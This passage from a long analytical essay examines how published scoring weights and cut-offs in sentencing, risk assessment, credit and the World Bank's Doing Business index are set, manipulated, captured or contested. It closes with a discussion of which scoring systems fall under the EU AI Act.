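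In the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, Congress raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams, which lowered the ratio to about 18 to 1. This was a compromise between senators who wanted equal treatment and others who preferred 20 to 1. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2011) then rebuilt its table around the new thresholds. In 2018 Congress let people sentenced under the old ratio ask for shorter terms. In 2021 the House voted 361 to 66 to abolish the difference, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

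The ratio was still 18 to 1 in the 2025 table, where 280 grams of crack and 5 kilograms of powder both have a base level of 30. Resch notes that the 2026 amendments do not change it. But prosecutors can change its effect without changing the table. In December 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told them to use the powder thresholds if they sought a mandatory minimum in a crack case. In February 2025 his successor, Pam Bondi, told them to charge the most serious offense they could readily prove, which is hard to reconcile with Garland's policy.

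Under the definitions used earlier, the ratio is a policy choice rather than manipulation, because Congress set it openly. It is also a poor example of hidden discretion, since critics could calculate the ratio from the statute and court records showed that most of the people it affected were Black. Critics knew which number to change but didn't have the votes, and fifteen years passed between the Commission's first attempt to abolish the ratio and the 2010 law.

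### Did judges' discretion pass to prosecutors?

Critics of sentencing guidelines have long predicted that limiting judges' discretion would shift it to prosecutors. Prosecutors decide what to charge, which charges to drop, and often which facts to put before the judge. If the guidelines attach a fixed number of months to those facts, control over them gives prosecutors more influence over the sentence.

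Ilene Nagel, then a member of the Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer looked for this in *A Tale of Three Cities* (1992). They examined case files in three federal districts and interviewed prosecutors, defense lawyers, judges and probation officers. Some prosecutors dropped charges that carried high minimums, agreed to omit a gun or some of the drugs from the facts, or rewarded defendants for "assistance" when they had given little. In their work on plea bargaining, Nagel and Schulhofer estimated that such deals evaded the guidelines in roughly 20 to 35 percent of cases that ended in a guilty plea. Prosecutors usually made these deals for defendants they felt sorry for.

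This is good evidence that prosecutors manipulated the inputs, since they were admitting to conduct that their own department's policy discouraged. It can't show how much power the guidelines had given them, because prosecutors also bargained over charges before 1987, and Nagel and Schulhofer had no comparable files from that period.

Studies that look only at the judge's decision can miss bias that enters earlier. Suppose two men do the same thing, but the prosecutor charges one with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum and the other with a lesser crime. If the judge gives each man the bottom of his guideline range, a study that compares sentences with ranges will find that the judge treated them equally. But the range depends partly on charging, bargaining and fact-finding, so controlling for it hides any bias at those stages. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial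 Disparity*, make this criticism of most earlier research on racial gaps and *Booker*.

In a second paper, *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (2014), Rehavi and Starr followed cases from arrest to sentence. Black defendants received sentences almost 10 percent longer than white defendants with similar records who were arrested for the same offense. Prosecutors' first charges explained most of the gap. The odds that a prosecutor would file a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high for Black defendants. The comparison relies on arrest codes, which only roughly describe what someone did, so defendants with the same code may have behaved differently. All the cases also come from the guidelines era, so they can't show whether prosecutors had less power over sentences before the guidelines.

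### Drug weights just above 280 grams

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, avoided the problem of unobserved behavior by using the 2010 change in the crack threshold. Before then, 280 grams had no special meaning, and only about 0.5 percent of federal crack cases had a recorded weight from 280 up to 290 grams. If only actual drug dealing determined the recorded weight, moving a legal threshold to 280 grams should have made little difference.

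The share rose by 3.3 percentage points, or about 300 of the 9,020 later cases in the sample. The increase was 3.4 points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 points for white defendants. The later period included only 544 white defendants, so Tuttle checked whether chance could explain the gap. He randomly assigned weights to white defendants 500 times, using the rates for Black and Hispanic defendants, and a gap as large as the real one appeared six times.

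A prosecutor can raise the drug weight without inventing any drugs, because the law counts everything a defendant is responsible for trafficking. That can include amounts that an informant describes or that other members of a conspiracy sold. When the police have seized nothing, or too little to reflect the scale of the offense, the court has to estimate the weight.

Tuttle considered several other explanations:

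- Dealers might have started carrying more, or police might have changed which cases they pursued. But records of drug seizures show no cluster at 280 grams, while prosecutors' own case files do.
- Prosecutors might have had proof of much larger amounts and stopped counting once they reached the threshold. But the share of cases above 290 grams didn't fall. The share between 50 and 280 grams did, by enough to account for about 80 percent of the new cluster, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.
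- The two sides might have agreed on 280 grams in plea bargains. But the cluster was larger among cases that went to trial.
- Black and Hispanic defendants might have dealt in larger amounts. But before 2010 the recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were distributed almost identically across the groups.

Most prosecutors had no cases in the cluster. Tuttle estimates that 22 to 30 percent of prosecutors were responsible for it, depending on the method. Prosecutors who had clustered cases at the old threshold of 50 grams tended to do so again at the new one, and those who moved to another district continued to do it there. He also found a larger racial gap in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur, with a gap of 2.3 percentage points in states above the median and 1.1 points in the others. This is suggestive, but states differ in many ways, and the searches don't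 show what any prosecutor thought.

Before the Supreme Court decided *Alleyne v. United States* in June 2013, a judge could find the drug weight that triggered a mandatory minimum on the balance of probabilities. Afterward, a jury had to find it beyond a reasonable doubt, unless the defendant admitted it. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1 percent in 2011–2013 to 6.8 percent in 2014–2016. Tuttle also found a sudden drop just after the ruling, but the estimate is imprecise, and in the narrowest window the drop could be due to chance. Still, one would expect the share to fall if some of the weights would not have convinced a jury.

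Like the Colombian scores just under 47, the cluster shows people adjusting an input to reach a known cut-off, and it is strong evidence for that part of the relocation claim. It is weaker evidence on whether discretion moved from judges to prosecutors, because Tuttle compares cases from 1999–2010 with cases from 2011–2015, both long after the guidelines began. The new law made an old practice visible by moving the threshold. Tuttle stresses that prosecutors had this power before 2010 and that the law shortened sentences overall.

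### Minnesota before and after

To find out whether discretion moved, a study needs cases from before and after a reform. Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, had them. Minnesota introduced guidelines in May 1980 that gave judges narrow ranges based on the seriousness of the conviction offense and the offender's record. They also determined who went to prison. They placed no limits on prosecutors, so Miethe expected clear signs of displacement if the theory was right. He compared three samples of people convicted of felonies in eight counties:

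| | 1978 | May 1980 – October 1981 | October 1981 – September 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,273 | 1,369 | 1,738 |
| Average seriousness of the main charge first filed (1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Prosecutor dismissed a charge in a bargain | 33 percent | 32 percent | 39 percent |
| Prosecutor reduced a charge in a bargain | 13 percent | 9 percent | 8 percent |
| Bargain over the sentence | 56 percent | 41 percent | 47 percent |
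| Any bargain | 76 percent | 65 percent | 75 percent |

Prosecutors didn't start filing much more serious charges to pressure defendants, and they didn't bargain more often overall. Miethe mainly examined whether race, sex, marital status and employment had come to matter more in their decisions, and found that, with a few exceptions, they hadn't. One exception was that unemployed people became less likely than employed people to get a bargain over their sentence. He suggests that daily work with judges and defense lawyers, informal office policies and the prospect of guidelines of their own limited what prosecutors could do.

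Miethe's results are evidence against the idea that displacement is inevitable, but they address a narrower question than the theory does. His main test would find no change if prosecutors gained a great deal of power and used it the same way on everyone. His samples also leave out people whose cases prosecutors dropped or reduced to misdemeanors before conviction, and they end less than two and a half years after the reform.

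Miethe's own figures for Ramsey County, which contains St. Paul, look rather like displacement. In 1978, after adjusting for differences between cases, he found that defendants there were 14 percentage points more likely than those in the six smaller counties to get a bargain over the sentence. By the last sample they were 54 points less likely. Meanwhile, their advantage in getting a charge dismissed grew from 14 points to 37. Lawyers in St. Paul seem to have bargained less over sentences, which the guidelines now largely fixed in serious cases, and more over charges, which the guidelines didn't fix. But these are differences between counties, so something else about St. Paul may explain the changes.

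Federal courts also differ from Minnesota's in that federal prosecutors can use drug weights and severe mandatory minimums, while the Minnesota grid depends mainly on what someone was convicted of. The studies support the weak version of the relocation claim for federal courts, where prosecutors have a lot of control over the inputs and some of them use it. They don't support the strong version. Judges regained sentencing discretion in 2005, but prosecutors kept their power to bring charges with mandatory minimums.

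### Virginia's quota for low risk

Sentencing guidelines are based mostly on what someone has done. Some states also give judges a score that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. When Virginia abolished parole in 1994, its legislature worried about filling the prisons and asked the state's sentencing commission to find out whether it could safely give other punishments to 25 percent of the nonviolent offenders bound for prison. The commission built a points sheet for people convicted of drug crimes, fraud and theft. Among other things, the sheet gave points for being young, male and unemployed.

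The commission chose the cut-off to meet the legislature's quota. When it introduced the sheet statewide in 2002, it recommended alternatives to prison for people who scored 35 or less. The legislature then asked whether more people could qualify, and in 2004 the commission raised the cut-off to 38. Someone with 37 points, who would have been considered too risky to divert in June of that year, qualified in July. The commission made this policy choice openly. But a judge who saw only the recommendation might have thought it was based solely on the defendant, when it also depended on how many people the state wanted to keep out of prison.

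Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing but didn't require judges to follow them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores still influenced judges, who gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

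Part of the reason is that judges have traditionally treated youth as grounds for leniency, while the sheet gave young people more points because they reoffend more. An article that the foundation Arnold Ventures supplied to The Washington Informer reports that judges systematically diverted young offenders despite their higher risk. The judges were probably following that tradition rather than misjudging the risk. The article also quotes Stevenson and Doleac's warning that even in the best conditions, risk predictions explain "only a tiny fraction of the variation in reoffending."

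In Virginia, judges kept much of their discretion. Whoever set the weights decided how many points youth was worth, and judges partly undid that decision case by case. Stevenson and Doleac's study is weaker evidence against Rudin's claim that transparent models are better for the justice system, because it compared sentencing with and without a score, while she compared transparent models with secret ones.

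### PATTERN and its moving cut-offs

The federal prison system uses a points sheet called PATTERN, which the Justice Department created under the First Step Act of 2018. It estimates the chance that a prisoner will return to crime after release, with separate sheets for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. The total puts each person at minimum, low, medium or high risk. Prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programs. In general, only those at minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier, so the cut-off between low and medium matters most.

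The Department published the first version in July 2019 and asked for comments. Critics said that some items would count against Black prisoners for reasons that had little to do with their behavior. The criticism led the Department to remove two of these items in January 2020: the prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether he had turned himself in to begin his sentence. The Department also gave prisoners more ways to lower their scores through programs.

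In March 2020 Attorney General William Barr told prisons to give priority for home confinement during the pandemic to people with a minimum risk score, though nobody had designed PATTERN for that use. Two months later ProPublica reported that the Bureau of Prisons had drawn up new cut-offs that made a minimum score harder to get, without telling the public. If the bureau had a good reason, such as a better estimate of who reoffended, it could have published that with the new cut-offs. Prisoners who had used the published sheet to add up their points could have got the right total but the wrong risk category.

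In late 2021 the Department also reported errors in how it had applied the sheet, and NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category. The review found that PATTERN overstated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, and understated the risk of violent reoffending for some groups. The Department corrected the errors with version 1.3 and moved the cut-offs in 2022. It estimated that 36 percent more Black men and 26 percent more Hispanic men could then qualify as minimum or low risk.

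Moving the cut-offs changed who could go home early, but not anyone's estimated chance of reoffending. The Department said openly that it wanted to reduce racial disparities, so critics could argue about that goal. Its review for 2023, published in 2024, found that version 1.3 still predicted reoffending well overall, but that its errors still differed between racial groups. The law requires the Department to keep checking the tool, which gives outsiders regular evidence about the weights. But the officials who set the cut-offs also commission the reviews, and the Department decides how to respond to them.

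### A detention score that nobody could pass

The Risk Classification Assessment, the immigration detention tool described earlier, differs from these scores because ICE uses it to help decide whether to hold migrants while their cases proceed, not to set punishment for a crime. Its method is simple but unpublished, and outsiders first learned it from Evans and Koulish.

The tool stopped recommending release in 2017. In February 2020 the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a public defense office, brought a class action, *Velesaca v. Decker*. They argued that ICE's New York office had in effect adopted a policy of releasing no one, although the law required officers to consider each person individually. The office had released about 47 percent of the people the tool rated low risk before the tool changed, and about 3 percent afterward.

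In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to win and ordered the office to stop applying such a policy. He was ruling on how the office treated people, and his order covered only New York. The order didn't require ICE to publish the tool or to let the tool recommend release again elsewhere.

This score provides the clearest evidence in this section of a weight-setter changing a formula to get a particular result. Transparency can't have caused the 2017 change, because the scoring sheet was not public. If it had been, anyone could have seen that even the lowest possible total no longer led to release.

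## The argument that open weights invite capture

ICE officials privately changed their own detention tool. Critics of open weights worry more about outsiders, such as a bank or a trade association, gaining lasting influence over the people who set a published score.

### What counts as capture

Political scientists had complained for decades that businesses controlled their regulators before the economist George Stigler offered a theory to explain it. He wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Governments can pay subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and firms can offer politicians votes and money in return. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory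 capture" never appears in Stigler's article.

One of Stigler's examples concerns published numbers, the legal limits on the size and weight of trucks. Every American state had such limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks threatened the railroads less because the average rail haul was long.

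Carrigan and Coglianese note an innocent explanation for the link with rail hauls. Thinly populated states may have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks may pose less danger there because fewer people use the roads. The Texas rule is harder to defend, since a truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. They ask the accuser to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, to show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and to show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. They accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms the bigger problem at present.

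A strict test for capture is especially useful for scores, because every change of weights benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that anyone looking for the winners from a regulation is virtually certain to find some. When the hypothetical lender replaced weights of 3, 2 and 1 with equal weights, 43 of every 1,000 applicants gained a loan and 43 others lost one. Each set of weights favored some applicants, so an observer who treated that as proof of capture could call either set captured.

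The test also separates capture from ordinary lobbying. Suppose a public loan program gives 2 points for each year of credit history, and a bankers' association asks for 3. That request is lobbying, even if the association's members would profit. If the association brings good evidence that long histories predict repayment and the agency agrees, this is still not capture, because the change serves the program's purpose. It would be capture if the association's efforts led the agency to keep giving it what it wanted against the evidence.

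If the legislature debates the weight and votes to set it at 3, that is democratic control. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is by the statutes Congress has passed. This makes it easier to distinguish capture from democratic control, since by this definition an agency that follows a bad statute isn't captured. But it doesn't help if an industry has captured the legislature, and Stigler thought industries got their favors from political parties.

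Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. A credit score with one weight that suits the banks would probably be a case of weak capture, and correcting that weight would make more sense than abandoning the score.

### Why a published sheet might be easy to capture

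Applied to scoring systems, the argument has four premises:

1. A published formula shows interested parties exactly which number to change.
2. The weights are few and one body sets them, so influence is cheap.
3. The people who gain are organized and the people who lose are scattered.
4. A number looks neutral, so people trust the result.

Publishing a model's weights saves lobbyists some work. An association that knows how much a year of credit history counts for can calculate how many of its members' customers would qualify if that year counted for more. But the people best placed to influence a formula often don't need to see it. ICE officials rewrote a secret scoring sheet, and the companies and regulators who objected to FICO's treatment of authorized users had never seen the model's point values.

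The best objection to this argument is that an interest group can capture a secret formula too, and the secrecy that Cofone and Strandburg criticize makes outsiders less likely to find out. If a bank asked SCHUFA for a particular weight in its unpublished mortgage score, no borrower could see the result or object to it.

The premise that shared weights are easier to influence is stronger, since winning over one committee takes less effort than winning over hundreds of loan officers. However, a change to a shared formula affects everyone it covers, including people who are able to oppose it. Stigler's data offer some support for this. In one of his samples, veterinarians were the only occupation with a well-defined group of customers, who were livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later.

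The richest party does not always win. Stigler reproduces a table of American oil import quotas from 1959, in which the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. By Stigler's figure, the quotas still cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices.

Stigler's explanation for the silence of the losers is that it doesn't pay them to find out what they are losing. The lender's switch to equal weights shows how this works. If a loan is worth $250 to an applicant, the 43 people who lose theirs lose

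43 × $250 = $10,750

between them, which is less than $11 for each of the 1,000 applicants. Nobody would spend an afternoon studying a scoring sheet to avoid an $11 risk.

But once the lender has made its decisions, the loss is concentrated on 43 people, who have each lost $250. They have a reason to care about the weights if they can discover that the weights were responsible. Stigler himself wrote that politics would be less biased against people with small stakes if information were easier to get. A published sheet makes information easier to get, but it doesn't organize the 43, who probably don't know one another.

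The historian Theodore Porter is usually cited for the idea that numbers look neutral. His *Trust in Numbers* (1995) describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict rules for weighing the costs and benefits of dams and flood defenses. A committee is less exposed to criticism if it tells an applicant "your score was 36" than if it says "we prefer other applicants."

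Porter's history also supports the other side. He argued that officials turn to fixed numerical rules when they are weak and distrusted by powerful outsiders, as the Corps was by railroads, utilities and rival agencies. On this account, a published rule is partly a concession to critics, because it limits what officials can do later. People don't always trust numbers either, as shown by the decades of criticism of the crack cocaine ratio. The premise is more plausible for dull details, such as which accounts count toward a credit history, because few people read those closely enough to see that someone chose them.

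### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, one of the best-documented cases of pressure on a public scoring method, grew partly out of capture theory. It ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2002 the economist Simeon Djankov, who later helped found the report, published a paper with three colleagues arguing that strict rules on starting a business mainly benefit politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss criticize the paper for treating regulation as either wholly public-spirited or captured.

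The report worked like a points sheet, except that it scored countries rather than people and had no cut-off. The Bank published the method, which scored each economy from 0 to 100 on ten topics, such as paying taxes and getting credit, and weighted the topics equally.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is the main account of what went wrong. The Bank hired the team, lawyers at WilmerHale, who reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. In 2017 the Bank was trying to persuade its member governments, including China, to increase its capital. Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their country's rank of 78 didn't reflect its reforms. In October the finished draft put China at 85.

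Over the next few days, senior staff considered three ways to raise it:

| Proposal | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average | Higher than 85 | Staff dropped it because it would also have raised China's peers |
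| Change three of China's data points | 78 | The Bank published it |

Managers looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage elsewhere. A Chinese law on secured loans met both criteria, because experts disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law. The three changes added nearly one point to China's overall score. Because that score weights ten topics equally, the changes must have added nearly ten points in total across the three topics they affected.

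The 2020 edition had similar problems. Djankov told staff to find a way to move Jordan out of first place on the list of most improved countries. When they found that Jordan's data were correct, they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia had bought a good deal of advice from the Bank, some of it on subjects the report measured. Djankov also had the team ignore three reforms in Azerbaijan. Then he brought forward a change in how the report measured how well countries protected minority investors, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change also lowered many other countries' scores.

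Machen and colleagues found no proof that Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, ordered improper changes, but thought his aides were probably doing what they believed he wanted. Djankov denied any role in revising the 2018 report. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her, in a statement quoted in Fox Business's *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. By then she was head of the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and kept her in the job.

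This would be hard to call capture by China under Carpenter and Moss's standard. The investigators said nobody should read their report as accusing Chinese officials of misconduct, because governments often took a legitimate interest in their ranking. The Bank's own managers had the motive and made the changes. This was manipulation in the sense used here, because the ranking's purpose gave no reason to adjust China's data for the sake of a capital increase, and the Bank told nobody about the changes.

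Openness probably didn't cause the pressure. Chinese officials wanted a better rank, and would have wanted one just as much if the Bank had published the ranks but kept the method secret. At first, the public method gave Kim a good answer to complaints. He told every government that complained to him, including China's, to make reforms that would count under the existing rules.

There is better evidence that openness displaced the pressure. Staff gave up one change of method because it would have helped other countries as well, and changed China's data because that affected only China. This counts against the claim that publication moves manipulation to the weights, since manipulation here seems to have moved from the method to the inputs, as in Colombia. Azerbaijan is a counterexample, because Djankov was willing to change the method even though this lowered many other scores along with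 the one he had in mind, and he could defend the change as an improvement in accuracy.

Openness didn't expose the altered data either. Anyone who recalculated China's score from the published data would have got the published figure. The irregularities came to light because employees reported them in June 2020, more than two years after the 2018 edition appeared. They did so only after Djankov had left, as many had feared that he would retaliate. The public method did help outsiders spot the effects of changes to the method. In 2018 Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated India's position and concluded that new methodology, rather than reform, had driven its rise. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry about how easily someone could manipulate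 the rankings.

### What can bind a weight-setter

The Bank's staff believed that its policy barred them from announcing a change of method and applying it in the same year. When Djankov did both in one year, none of them could produce a written rule against it. Machen and colleagues thought that clear written procedures would also have made it easier for employees to object. They recommended that the Bank write its procedures down, require senior approval for changes of method, have outsiders audit the data, and consider giving researchers the underlying figures. The Bank discontinued the report in September 2021, so nobody found out whether these measures would have worked there.

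Other institutions have tried most of the available safeguards, and the firmest is legislation. An American rule, for example, bars lenders' scoring models from counting age against loan applicants who are 62 or over, even if the lenders' data would support it. A lobby would have to change the law to get around the rule. But legislation makes bad numbers equally hard to change, as the history of the sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine shows.

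An independent commission is easier to persuade with evidence. Federal law limits how many members of the U.S. Sentencing Commission can belong to one party and reserves some of its seats for judges. That independence let the Commission oppose the crack ratio long before Congress did, though Congress could still overrule it.

Public notice and comment can change a score, as it did with PATTERN, the federal prisons' risk score, but it also gives organized groups another chance to influence the result. Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee studied about 30 American rules and almost 1,700 comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). They found that agencies tended to adjust final rules to suit businesses, but not other commenters. The rules weren't scoring systems, and businesses may have sent better comments. Still, the study suggests that some commenters can have more influence than others even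 when all have the right to comment.

Keeping a log of changes takes less work. The Sentencing Commission publishes a numbered list of its amendments to the guidelines with a reason for each, so a reader can trace when and why a number changed. No one seems to have measured well whether such logs deter manipulation, but they do help investigators. When the World Bank learned of the irregularities, it announced in its *Doing Business data irregularities statement* (2020) that it would review every data change made after the formal review stage in the last five reports. The Bank could do this only because it could tell the later figures from the earlier ones.

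Few weight-setters publish the alternatives they rejected. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing came close by reporting what different cut-offs would do. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre does something similar for the Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on dozens of indicators. It audits the index and publishes the range of ranks each country could get under different weights and other assumptions, so readers can see whether a country's position depends on the weights. If *Doing Business* had published its rejected options in 2017, the list would have included two recalculations that staff had considered to benefit one country. The managers would then have had to explain them or lie again by leaving them out.

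Outside revalidation has a mixed record. Outside experts can find a fault, but someone with authority over the weight-setter has to insist on the repair. In Idaho, revalidation led to reform because a court acted on what experts had found wrong with the care-budget formula. In 2013, an independent panel under Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, recommended that the World Bank drop the overall ranking from *Doing Business*, but the Bank kept it.

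The last safeguard is to separate the people who set the weights from those who profit from them. The Bank had formally barred *Doing Business* employees from giving paid advice on the indicators they measured, but several told the investigators that such conflicts were unavoidable. Colleagues who sold advice to governments lobbied the team on those governments' behalf, and the Bank as a whole wanted to show that its advice improved a country's score. A public loan program could go further and bar a consulting firm from designing its score while the firm also works for banks that stand to gain.

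Written notice would have made it much harder to rush through the change that hurt Azerbaijan, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from altering China's data. To prevent that, the Bank needed to audit the inputs and let employees report a superior without losing their jobs.

### Hand-written rules and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act could impose several of these procedures on scoring systems. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits, and some that assess the risk of reoffending (DLA Piper, 2026). Providers of high-risk systems must document their main design choices and the reasons for them, keep logs, and test for accuracy. The documentation goes to regulators rather than the public, but whoever sets the weights would at least have to write down a reason.

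These duties apply only to an "AI system," which the Act defines as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the preamble, says this definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations." A lender's scoring system seems to fit that exclusion if a committee picks the weights 3, 2 and 1 and a computer adds up the points.

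The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give more detail. They say that inference can take place while someone is building a system as well as when someone is using it. A finished sheet that only adds three numbers can therefore count as AI if a program learned the numbers from past cases. Applying the guidelines to the kinds of score discussed so far gives roughly these results:

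| Scoring system | Relevant part of the definition or guidelines | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor adds up CHADS2 in her head | The system must run on a machine | Outside |
| A committee chooses 3, 2 and 1, and a spreadsheet adds the points | Fixed human rules, with no learning, reasoning or modeling at any stage | Outside |
| SLIM finds 3, 2 and 1 from 20,000 old loans | Learning from data while building the system | Probably inside |
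| An analyst runs a logistic regression and rounds the results | Learning from past outcomes is AI, but long-established methods may be only "basic data processing" | Disputed |
| Experts write down their knowledge, and software reasons from it to a conclusion | Expert systems are AI | Inside |

The regression row matters most in practice, because lenders have built scorecards this way for decades. The guidelines mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on systems that fall outside the definition, but that passage is about software that improves or speeds up established optimization methods, not scores that predict default. Excluding every regression would also remove many credit scores from the Act's entry on creditworthiness, which lawmakers probably didn't intend. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

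The committee's spreadsheet is also hard to distinguish from an expert system, since people write the rules in both. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI because those systems use knowledge supplied by doctors to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Arkansas's home-care software, with its long series of branching conditions, could be described either way. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) argued that the draft guidelines had magnified the recital's contradictions about human-written rules.

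The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since governments run many programs that apply fixed rules, such as tax calculators, and a law about AI would become unmanageable if it covered them all. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to a hand-written score.

Oddly, two lenders could publish the same scoring sheet, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and have different duties. The one that used SLIM would probably have to document its choices, while the one whose committee chose the numbers would not, even though the committee had more freedom and less evidence. American credit law, by contrast, favors scores that lenders derive from data. A European lender that wanted to avoid the Act could fit the weights with software and then present them as the committee's judgment. The Act would still apply to that score, but a regulator who had only the sheet couldn't tell how the weights were chosen.

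The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not close the gap. They repeat that a system must meet the definition of an AI system before it can be high-risk, and that not every automated decision-making system does.

Even for the scores that the Act covers, the duties have been delayed. The definition has applied since February 2, 2025, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028.

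The high-risk duties will apply to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private lender that introduces a fitted score in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it leaves the design largely alone. It is unclear whether new weights alone would count as a significant change, so the lender has a reason to keep its old ones.

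## The argument that open weights let people contest them

The people a score harms can read a published sheet as easily as a lobby can, and supporters of open weights expect them to object to what they find. How much the sheet helps depends on what they want to contest. The hypothetical lender's refused applicant, who scored 36 against a cut-off of 40, might object to any of four things:

| What she contests | Her objection | What she needs to see | Who could change it |
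|---|---|---|---|
| An input | The clerk entered five years of credit history instead of seven | Her own record and the counting rule | The branch |
| The arithmetic | The lender added up her points wrongly | Her record and the weights | The branch |
| A weight | A year at the same address should earn more than 1 point | Past loans, the sheets the lender rejected and its reasons | Whoever sets the weights |
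| The target | Three missed payments is the wrong definition of default | The definition and the reasons for it | The lender's management or a legislature |

Correcting the clerk's entry would raise her total to 40 and get her the loan without changing anyone else's score. She would also reach 40 if the lender raised the weight for time at address from 1 to 3, but that would change other applicants' totals too. The employee who hears her complaint can't change the weight, and probably shouldn't be able to. Individual appeals can therefore usually correct only the inputs and the arithmetic.

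The German research institute iff, which surveyed 100 banks and online retailers about unjustified credit refusals, lists causes of both kinds. Sometimes a credit bureau has recorded a bill as unpaid although the customer has settled it, and she can ask for a correction. But young people and immigrants are often refused because they have no credit history. Their records are accurate, so they can only object to how the score treats people like them. Complaints about SCHUFA's new score were of the same two kinds.

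### The right to contest and its limits

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, American law professors, made the legal case for contestation in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They thought American policy relied too heavily on checks of whole systems, such as audits, and neglected the person who receives a wrong decision. That person often knows something the designer doesn't, so hearing them can correct mistakes. Kaminski and Urban also think a hearing respects the person's dignity.

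Under American credit card law, a cardholder can dispute a charge by writing to the card company within 60 days. The company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but doesn't set out steps like these, so a lot depends on what each company chooses to offer.

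Credit card disputes are also easier to judge than disputes over weights. A charge is wrong if the cardholder didn't buy the item or the amount is incorrect. No such test can settle whether a weight should be 1 or 2 when both predict default equally well. Someone hearing that dispute would need another reason to choose between them, such as fairness to young applicants, and the authority to apply it.

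In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford describe ten limits of transparency, several of which apply even to a score that anyone can read. Disclosure changes little if nobody has to respond to what critics find. It also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, and people can look at every part of a system without understanding how it behaves. The crack cocaine ratio supports their objection, since it lasted for decades even though everyone could see it. This is an argument against relying on publication alone, but it doesn't favor secrecy, because people can't act on weights they have never seen.

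To get a published weight changed, people first have to learn that someone scored them and understand the score well enough to see what is wrong. They then need a forum that will hear their complaint and can change the weight.

People often don't even learn that they were scored. Many German online shops ask a credit bureau about a customer before she has chosen how to pay. If the result is poor, the shop doesn't offer payment by invoice or in installments. *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026) points out that she sees fewer options but doesn't see that anyone has assessed her. In November 2026 the conference of Germany's data protection authorities declared the practice generally unlawful. In its view, a shop may normally check a customer's credit only after she has picked a payment method that carries a risk of default.

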